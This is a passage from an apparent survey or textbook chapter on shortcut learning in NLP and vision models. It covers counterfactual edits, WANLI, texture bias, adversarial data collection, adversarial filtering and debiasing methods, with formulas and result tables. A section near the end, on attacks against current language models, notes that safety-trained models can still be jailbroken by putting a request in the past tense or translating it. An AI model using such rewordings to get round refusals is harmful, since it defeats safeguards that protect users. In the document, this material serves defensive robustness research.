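The edits remove the classifier's weights on "book" and "movie", as they should. But they also remove its weight on "good", because the editor reversed the review by adding "not" and left "good" in place. As a result, "good" appears in both positive and negative reviews, just as "book" does.

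Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to the label may be different at test time. In the training data, both follow normal distributions centred on a value that depends on the label:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I).$$

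The two kinds of feature play the same part in these equations, so a model fitted by least squares uses both. The robust solution gives the spurious features no weight:

$$w_{inv} = [\,\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\; 0\,],$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the robust features.

A complete edit shifts all the robust features by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves their centre from $y\mu_r$ to $-y\mu_r$. It also reverses the label and leaves $x_s$ alone. In the edited half of the data, the spurious features therefore point to the wrong label exactly as strongly as they point to the right one in the original half. The two halves cancel:

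$$\text{Cov}(x_s, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s = 0.$$

Least squares on the combined data then gives $w_{inv}$, even though no editor identified the spurious features.

The robust features consist of $x_{r1}$, which the editors change, and $x_{r2}$, which they don't. The same cancellation applies to $x_{r2}$, so its covariance with the label is also zero and the model gives it no weight. In the combined data, unedited robust features are indistinguishable from spurious ones.

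Whether such incomplete edits are worse than none depends on how much they miss. Proposition 1 of the paper assumes that all variances are 1 and that $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ each have length 1. At test time the robust features behave as before, while the spurious features are random noise unrelated to the label. The error $\ell$ of a model is the average squared difference between its output and that of the robust solution. Let $a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$, which under these assumptions is the share of the robust signal that the editors changed. The proposition states that incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if

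$$a < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

This constant is wrong because of a slip in the paper's appendix. One step of the proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label. With that correlation included, the errors are

$$\ell_{\text{no edits}} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \ell_{\text{incomplete}} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

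and incomplete edits are worse only when $a < \tfrac{1}{2}$. If the editors change a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice the 0.17 of a model trained without edits. If they change 60% of it, the error is 0.125, so the edits help, although the published threshold implies that they do harm.

The threshold also depends on how the shortcut behaves at test time. Suppose that the spurious features now point to the wrong label as strongly as they pointed to the right one in training. The error without edits then rises from $1/6$ to $7/18$, while the error with incomplete edits stays the same, because that model ignores the spurious features. Incomplete edits are then worse than no edits only when $a < \tfrac{1}{8}$, so even patchy editing can be worthwhile when the shortcut fails this badly.

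### Edits seen and unseen in training

To test whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and their 700 edited copies. The comparison model was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pairs with each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

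| Training data | Words swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words swapped | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on swapped words raised accuracy on them by 4.5 points but lowered it on all five other types of change. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because they include many changes that resemble the other types.

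Some of this harm depended on which pairs the researchers happened to use. When they repeated the experiment with five different samples of SNLI, the model trained on swapped words beat the ordinary model on every type, including the five it had not seen. Training on insertions still lowered accuracy on negation by 9 points, but the negation test has only 80 examples, so even this figure is uncertain.

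Joshi and He also tested BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, by replacing 683 of its 9,427 training examples with edited ones. Training on edits that swapped words improved accuracy on all the types of edit they tested, including by almost 10 points on changed numbers. Only training on negation edits did slightly worse than training on ordinary data, on two other types. So a model can carry over what it learns from one kind of edit to another, and the problem the linear model describes can occur but doesn't always.

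More types of edit did help. The researchers kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples, started with insertions only, and added other types one at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with variety, and with every type included it was higher than with 1,400 ordinary pairs. Above about 2,000 examples, however, ordinary pairs did better, which is consistent with the result for 8,300 pairs. New ordinary examples keep adding new words and situations, while workers who edit more examples seem to repeat the kinds of change they have already made.

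A better pretrained model may gain less from augmented data. On MNLI, BERT had nearly the same accuracy with augmented and ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa had lower accuracy with augmented data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%).

### How editing can strengthen a shortcut

The argument for counterfactual edits applies only to the words that editors leave unchanged, and the words they add can become clues themselves. In SNLI, 52% of the original hypotheses containing a negation word were labeled *contradiction*, and adding the edited pairs raised this to 66%. Workers had evidently fallen back on using negation to write contradictions, the habit that produced the clue in the first place. "No" is one of the ten words they inserted most often when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

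Word overlap also became a stronger clue to entailment. Among pairs whose premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis words, the share labeled as entailment rose from 66% to 77%.

Joshi and He tested whether this affected the models. On MNLI pairs whose hypothesis has a negation word but is not a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on augmented ones. On the negation stress test, the same change in training data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6%. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness and guessed that this was the cause. Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS, so these experiments can't show whether the stronger overlap clue did further damage.

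Larger edits might avoid some of the repetition. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely, so that each new review resembled the original but did not copy most of its wording. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on people's minimal edits. However, the freer rewrites also change words that are not relevant to the label, and automatic edits can end up with the wrong label.

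### Examples written by a model and checked by people

If crowdworkers run out of new ideas, a language model can supply the text and leave the workers to judge it. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built an NLI dataset this way in four stages:

1. They trained a large RoBERTa model on MNLI and picked out the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training. To each of these they added the four most similar examples with the same label, judged by the model's internal representations.
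2. They showed each group of five to GPT-3 and had it write five new pairs that followed the same pattern.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which the RoBERTa model's predictions had fluctuated most from one saved stage of training to another.
4. Two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair and could revise or discard it.

In one group, the original pair equates a 5% chance that a part has no defects with a 95% chance that it has a defect. GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". The new pair uses the same form of reasoning as the original but almost none of its words, which is the opposite of a minimal edit.

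The first stage identifies examples of intermediate difficulty for the model. These probably include many counterexamples to shortcuts, since a model takes longer to learn those. The researchers did not have to specify the shortcuts.

The finished dataset has 107,885 pairs. The table compares large RoBERTa models trained on different combinations of data. The last column gives scores on a hand-written test of many aspects of language, and both scores are percentages.

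| Training data | Number of pairs | HANS | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
| MNLI plus edited SNLI pairs with high overlap | 485,000 | 79.0 | 67.8 |
| MNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 71.6 |
| MNLI with 103,000 pairs replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1 | 71.0 |
| WANLI alone | 103,000 | 89.3 | 72.7 |

The gain on HANS can't come only from the entailed items. The WANLI model averages 89.3%, so even if it got every entailed item right, it must have scored at least $2 \times 89.3 - 100 = 78.6\%$ on the non-entailed half, where the heuristics fail. He's talk reports 56.2% on that half for a large RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. The gain there is therefore at least 22 points, even though WANLI contains no sentences written for HANS.

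Models trained on WANLI alone did better on HANS and most of the other tests than models trained on both WANLI and MNLI. Liu and colleagues suggest that MNLI's many easy examples dilute the useful ones. The earlier repairs had kept all of MNLI in the training data.

The experiment doesn't show which stage produced the gain. GPT-3's writing, the choice of examples and the human labels all changed at once, and testing them separately would have meant paying for several more datasets. The workers revised only 3.5% of the labelled pairs. This was partly deliberate, because workers given more freedom to rewrite in pilot studies had brought back the familiar artifacts.

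WANLI still contains clues to the label. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on a version of WANLI with balanced labels, compared with 49.6% on a sample of MNLI of the same size and 33.3% for guessing. Some individual words still predict the label, but they are mostly different from those in MNLI. They include "second" and "was", and there is no obvious explanation for them. GPT-3 was also poor at writing contradictions, so only about 15% of the pairs have that label.

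### Texture and shape in images

Image researchers can vary a suspected shortcut more thoroughly, because a program can repaint a picture without changing what it shows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) began by testing whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. Silhouettes and line drawings could not settle this, because they look very unlike the photographs in ImageNet, the standard training set. Networks did badly on them, but might have done badly on any unfamiliar style.

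The researchers therefore made 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, in which the shape of one object has the surface of another. A standard network, ResNet-50, labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant". People saw the pictures for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither answer. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

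$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

Among answers that matched either the picture's shape or its texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks. A substantial number of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

To stop networks from relying on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This is the reverse of a counterfactual edit, because the label stays the same while the texture changes. Texture then no longer predicts the label, so a network has to use something else. Unlike counterfactual editing, this method requires someone to identify the shortcut first.

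ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The cue-conflict pictures were made with a different restyling technique, so the network had not simply learned to undo one program's effects. A second check used networks that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among their top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the repainted version. Small patches are nearly enough for the ordinary task, which helps explain why networks learn texture, and the repainting removed most of the useful information in them.

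The change had a cost on ordinary photographs:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Repainted pictures | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then further training on ordinary pictures | 76.7 | 75.1 |

The network with the 81% shape bias lost 16 points of accuracy, and the small gain in accuracy came from a different network, the one in the last row. Training on repainted pictures alone also made the network better at handling noise, changes in contrast and most other distortions, none of which it had seen in training. Blurring was an exception, perhaps because the network had come to depend on the fine detail that brushwork adds to the repainted pictures.

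A network can prefer shape to texture without recognising an object by its whole outline. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reports that standard networks respond to short stretches of edge and how these connect, but not to how an object's parts fit together. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) shows that the gap with people persists in newer networks. On cue-conflict pictures without shading, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. By the earlier measure, their shape bias was 56%, much higher than ResNet-50's 22%, though the pictures were different. People told to name the shape were right 87% of the time. The networks had no such instruction, but even their shape and texture answers together made up only 62% of trials.

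In a larger comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks with varied designs and training. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes the three main alterations: black silhouettes, patches of texture such as fur without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which keep its inner details but destroy its overall shape. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever only the silhouette was left. Silhouettes look so little like photographs that some of that difference may come from their unfamiliar style, a problem the cue-conflict pictures avoided.

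## Training on adversarial examples

Unlike the counterexamples already described, adversarial examples are inputs that researchers write, alter or select because a particular model gets them wrong. Researchers have done this by adding misleading text to existing inputs, paying people to write new inputs while a model answers them, and deleting the examples that a model easily gets right. Training on these examples usually improves a model's score on the same kind of test, but much less often on other kinds.

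### Adding a misleading sentence

SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph. A model can often find it by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking out a name, date or number of the right type. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this shortcut by adding a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Their procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

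1. A program changes the meaning of the question by replacing some words with opposites and some names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list with 26 types. In this case it is "Central Park".
3. The program combines the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
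4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

AddSent then tries each approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. The models' average F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they examined more closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right came from the added sentence.

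People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions, and people make occasional mistakes on any version. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2, while the four models averaged 43.

To see whether training would help, Jia and Liang ran the first three steps on every SQuAD training example and retrained the BiDAF model on both the original and altered paragraphs. They also made a second test that puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers (for a person, "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean"). The table gives BiDAF's F1 scores.

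| Test | Trained on original paragraphs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Sentence added at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentence added at the start, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model's score had nearly recovered on the first adversarial test, but most of the gain disappeared on the second. In the altered training paragraphs, the misleading sentence always came last and took its fake answer from the same short list. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject those fake answers. The second test changes both the position and the answers, so it can't show which mattered more. The model probably did not ignore every last sentence, because its score hardly fell on the original paragraphs, where the last sentence can contain the answer.

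An obvious remedy is to vary the position of the added sentence. According to *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022), Wang and Bansal did this in 2018 and reported that their models became more robust. But every added sentence is still a distractor built from the question, so the training covers only one kind of attack.

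### Writing against a live model

People can vary their attacks more than a program can. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to find a model's mistakes over three rounds. Each worker saw a passage and a target label, such as *contradiction*, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The worker then immediately saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones.

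If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. The researchers discarded pairs that were still in dispute. The test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and that passed this check. The training sets also include pairs that the model answered correctly, and nobody checked those labels.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and made it the next target.

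| Round | Passages | Model attacked | Its training data | Attempts that were verified model errors | New training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 18.3% | 16,946 |
| 2 | Wikipedia | RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 8.1% | 45,460 |
| 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | RoBERTa | the same plus round 2 | 8.6% | 100,459 |

In each of rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, crowd workers tried to fool several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds, so that the workers would not exploit the quirks of one model. The models' training data included FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence. The error rate on the workers' examples fell by more than half after round 1, but the change from BERT to RoBERTa may explain much of that. Between rounds 2 and 3, which both used RoBERTa, the error rate on Wikipedia passages fell only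 from 8.1% to 6.9%.

BERT's scores show what each round of data added. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 33% on the three adversarial tests.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
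| plus all three | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

The round 1 test consists of examples this model got wrong, so its rise from 0% to 44.2% is weak evidence that the new data is valuable. RoBERTa scored 47.6% on the same test after training only on SNLI and MNLI.

Adding the round 1 data to BERT's training set raised its score on the round 2 test by less than four points. Adding the round 2 data raised its score on the round 3 test by about four points, to the level of guessing. BERT improved by more than 12 points on each of these tests only after training on data from the same round.

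Even those gains may not come from better inference. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on all the data but showed it only the hypotheses. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, almost as high as the full model's 48.9% and 44.4%. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MNLI had scored 29.4% and 32.2%. The adversarial training data must therefore contain clues in the hypotheses that also work on the test sets, and the full model could have used them too. Nie and colleagues conclude instead that the tests are so hard that a full model can do no better than one without the premise. They rule out poor training data as the cause because RoBERTa trained only on the adversarial data scored about 86% on MNLI.

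The benefit on other tests was uneven. With all three rounds added, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose from 90.6% to 91.0%. On the stress tests, its score rose from 62.1% to 80.6% for numerical reasoning and by four to five points for antonyms. Workers had often used numbers to fool the model; they appeared in 38% of a sample of round 1 items and 32% of a sample from round 2. Scores barely moved for negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), although Nie and colleagues write that the new data helped with both.

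### Adversarial and ordinary questions compared

Workers on Adversarial NLI had different instructions, pay and source texts from those who wrote SNLI and MNLI, and they also had a model to beat. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the model by randomly assigning workers to write questions against BERT, against the ELECTRA model, or with no model. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for each and received the same basic pay, but the adversarial writers earned a bonus for every question the model got wrong.

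The researchers built three training sets of 11,330 questions each from the questions written to fool BERT and the ordinary ones. The first set contained only questions that BERT got wrong, the second a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, and the third ordinary questions. Each set had the same number of questions per passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set, averaged over ten runs.

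| Test set | BERT's mistakes | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Earlier questions written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |

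Training on adversarial data helped on the first three tests, all of which people had also written to fool a model, but training on ordinary questions worked better on the last four. The pattern was stronger for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of 12 test sets from other sources when trained on ordinary questions.

The most surprising results are in the middle column, where random adversarial questions were usually better training data than the ones BERT had got wrong. Nie and colleagues had found verified model errors more useful than unverified examples, but their test sets consisted entirely of model errors.

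A likely reason is that writers who are paid for questions a model gets wrong avoid the subjects it handles well. In the held-out data, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that BERT got wrong. Questions beginning with "who" also became rarer. In samples of 100, numerical reasoning was more common among the adversarial questions, which may explain the gain on DROP, where many questions need arithmetic.

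Mixing the new training questions with 23,100 existing ones reduced the harm. After training on the mix, RoBERTa scored 45.7% on BioASQ when the new questions were random adversarial ones and 43.1% when they were ordinary ones. On NewsQA, it still scored lower with the adversarial questions, at 41.6% compared with 44.2%.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected data in a single round against fixed models. If a model improves after each round, writers can no longer earn bonuses by exploiting its old weaknesses and have to look for new ones, so the data should gradually cover more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021).

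The researchers used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books, to make so many rounds affordable. Workers wrote hypotheses that either followed from a paragraph or did not. One group worked without a model, another faced the same RoBERTa model throughout, and the third faced one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed a label check. NLI researchers then wrote 1,000 test items about the same paragraphs without a model, and 979 passed a check by crowdworkers.

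Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the twentieth, the model trained on data from the group with the changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It scored 84.4%, which implies that the ordinary-data model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The same data also helped a different model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% with it and 83.1% with ordinary data, but this is only 16% fewer errors, so some of the benefit seems specific to RoBERTa.

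The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied. They also had weaker clues to the label:

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Changing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailment among pairs with over 90% word overlap (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

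The early lead for ordinary data is what we would expect from the single-round experiment, even though the two studies seem to disagree. Data written against the fixed model also beat ordinary data by the end, so updating the model doesn't fully explain the later reversal. The amount of data per paragraph may also matter. Wallace and colleagues finished with about 700 examples for each paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions for each passage. Even if writers avoid easy subjects, 700 examples can still include enough on those subjects for the model to learn from.

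Wallace and colleagues also kept the attempts the model answered correctly, and started from a RoBERTa model already trained on three ordinary NLI datasets. In the randomised experiment, adversarial questions did less harm under conditions similar to both of these.

The two studies differ most in their tests. Kaushik and colleagues used questions from other datasets, while Wallace and colleagues mainly used new hypotheses about the paragraphs in the training data. When Wallace and colleagues tested on HANS and the mismatched part of MNLI, the models trained on each of the three kinds of data scored about the same as each other and as the original RoBERTa model. Twenty rounds of attacks therefore improved the model's handling of ten paragraphs without measurably improving its performance on other texts. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much to collect, although Wallace and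 colleagues argue that the examples are worth the price because fewer are needed.

### Filtering out the easy examples

Researchers can also get harder training data from an existing dataset by deleting the easy part. *AFLite*, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI and other datasets. It works as follows:

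1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a small random sample of the data, then set that sample aside.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Split these examples at random many times. For each split, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
4. Give each example $i$ a predictability score:

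$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}.$$

5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, as long as these exceed a threshold, and return to step 3. Stop when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset has reached its target size.

If simple classifiers trained on other examples can predict an example's label, that example probably shares a pattern with them. Repeating the filtering matters because deleting one group of examples can change which patterns predict the labels of the rest. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining data. It scored 62.6% on a set of the same size produced by the full procedure.

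A large RoBERTa model trained on 182,000 filtered SNLI pairs did better on the non-entailed half of HANS than one trained on all 550,000 pairs, and much better than one trained on 182,000 randomly chosen pairs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random third | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered third | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

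After filtering, the counterexamples already in the data probably make up a larger share of it. But part of the gain could come from the model answering "not entailment" more often in general, as with BERT after the subject-object swaps. On the stress tests, the results from the full and filtered sets were within two points of each other.

Results for images were less encouraging. On a set of difficult photographs, a network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%. That was higher than the 8.5% for a random 40% but lower than the 20.6% for all of ImageNet, so filtering did not make up for the lost data.

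### What a test built against one model measures

Le Bras and colleagues also proposed filtered datasets as harder benchmarks. Filtering SNLI with a stricter threshold lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6% and human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8%. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to building benchmarks from a model's failures, whether by filtering or by having people write examples that fool it. They argue that collecting these failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. The collection may leave out skills that the task requires but the model already has, and it can reward a new model for making different mistakes instead of fewer.

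The second problem follows from simple arithmetic. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the sets of items that models A and B get wrong. On a test made up of A's mistakes, A scores zero and B scores

$$1 - \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A|}.$$

Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and model B gets 200 wrong, including 20 that A also got wrong. If the test consists of the 100 items A got wrong, B scores 80% on it even though B makes twice as many mistakes as A overall. A developer could exploit this by training B on data unlike A's, so that the two models rarely get the same items wrong.

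In Adversarial NLI, workers wrote the round 3 test examples to fool RoBERTa. The RoBERTa model trained on the first two rounds scored 20.4% on that test, while its BERT counterpart scored 33.4%, about chance for three labels. RoBERTa scored lower even though it was almost five points better than BERT on MNLI.

Researchers can collect adversarial examples against several different models so that the data is less closely tied to any one of them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which presents a platform for this kind of data collection, describes a fourth round of Adversarial NLI that uses two models with different designs for this reason. It also argues that a model's worst performance matters more than its average in a critical system. This is a good reason to look for failures, but it doesn't make it fair to rank models on a collection of them.

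Another reply is that models often share weaknesses. When Jia and Liang chose misleading sentences against one BiDAF model, the other three models they tested also fell to F1 scores between 32.7 and 37.4. When they instead searched for strings of ten words that need not make sense, the strings chosen against that BiDAF model reduced its score to 4.8 but left the others between 46.4 and 60.5. Le Bras and colleagues found that filtering SNLI with ESIM, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, still lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 13.7 points.

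Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection by filtering the evaluation sets of four tasks with each of 18 models in turn, then scoring all 18 on the remaining examples. Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests for all the models, so the models did share weaknesses. On MNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

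The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models did especially badly when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did. Some of this instability is noise, because all the scores on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI fell between about 35% and 45%. The filter also kept too many items on which human annotators had disagreed, so a model's rank could depend on items with no clear answer. A smaller check on Adversarial NLI and a similar reading-comprehension set gave broadly the same results.

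The evidence supports Bowman and Dahl's objection to using adversarial sets to rank models. The objection applies less directly to training, since examples written to fool RoBERTa also improved ALBERT. But the missing "when" and "who" questions show that selecting examples for one model's failures can leave gaps in the training data.

### Attacks on current language models

Adversarial training of today's language models usually aims at safety rather than correct labels. Developers train the model on requests altered to get around its refusals, so that it will refuse a harmful request however a user words it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) that models trained this way remain vulnerable to changes as simple as putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language. They attribute this to training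 sets that cover too little of what people might write.

Many recent methods don't search for new wordings at all. They use *continuous* attacks, which slightly shift the numbers that represent the words in whatever direction most increases the model's loss. This is much cheaper than testing one phrase after another. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a way to concentrate on the hardest examples. In outline, their method solves

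$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D_f(Q \,\|\, \hat P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_{adv}(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_{adv}$ is the loss on an attacked example, and $\hat P$ gives every training example equal weight. $Q$ is any other set of weights whose distance from $\hat P$, measured by $D_f$, is at most $\rho$. The model therefore trains against the least favourable weighting within that limit. This changes how much each training request counts, but it doesn't add new ones.

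Hu and colleagues instead enlarge the set of requests. They generate varied, realistic examples with diffusion language models, which can produce a prompt and response together, and then apply continuous attacks to those examples. They report substantially greater robustness than earlier methods, which supports their view that narrow coverage was a large part of the problem. The variety of requests is still limited by the model that generates them, so training would include few requests in styles that model rarely produces.

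## Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Adversarial filtering deletes the examples that are easy for a model. A less drastic approach keeps all the data but gives more weight to the examples on which the shortcut fails. This works well when a dataset has one known shortcut. When it has two, a model that stops using one may make more mistakes on inputs where the other gives the wrong answer.

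### Training beside a biased model

Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues both used this approach for NLI in 2019. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, describe the general method. Researchers first build an auxiliary model that relies on the shortcut, for example by showing it only the hypothesis. The main model then concentrates on the examples that the auxiliary model gets wrong. One way to arrange this is to multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and apply the loss to the result:

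$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_b(y \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p_b$ comes from the biased model and $p_\theta$ from the main one. Suppose there are two labels and the main model is undecided between them. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so does the product, and the example pushes the main model towards the correct label with a strength of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. If the biased model gives the correct label only 0.1, the push is 0.9, nine times as strong. At test time, the main model works alone.

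To build the biased model, researchers have to know the shortcut. Later versions avoid this by using a very small auxiliary model, or one that has seen few examples, in the hope that it will learn only shortcuts. Korakakis and Vlachos object that the main model may not use the same shortcuts as this weaker one. Their own method relies on the main model's errors instead. A small second network $g_\phi$ gives each training example a weight, and the two networks take turns on the same objective:

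$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_i g_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

The main model $f_\theta$ is trained to lower the weighted loss $\ell$, while the second network is trained to raise it by giving more weight to examples on which the main model has a high loss. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Must know the shortcut | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 84.4 | 62.6 |
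| Product with a biased model | yes | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| Less weight where a biased model is overconfident | yes | 84.3 | 69.1 |
| Product with a very small BERT | no | 83.2 | 67.9 |
| Biased model trained on few examples | no | 82.3 | 69.7 |
| Extra training on examples the model forgot or never learned | no | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Minimax weighting | no | 83.6 | 72.8 |

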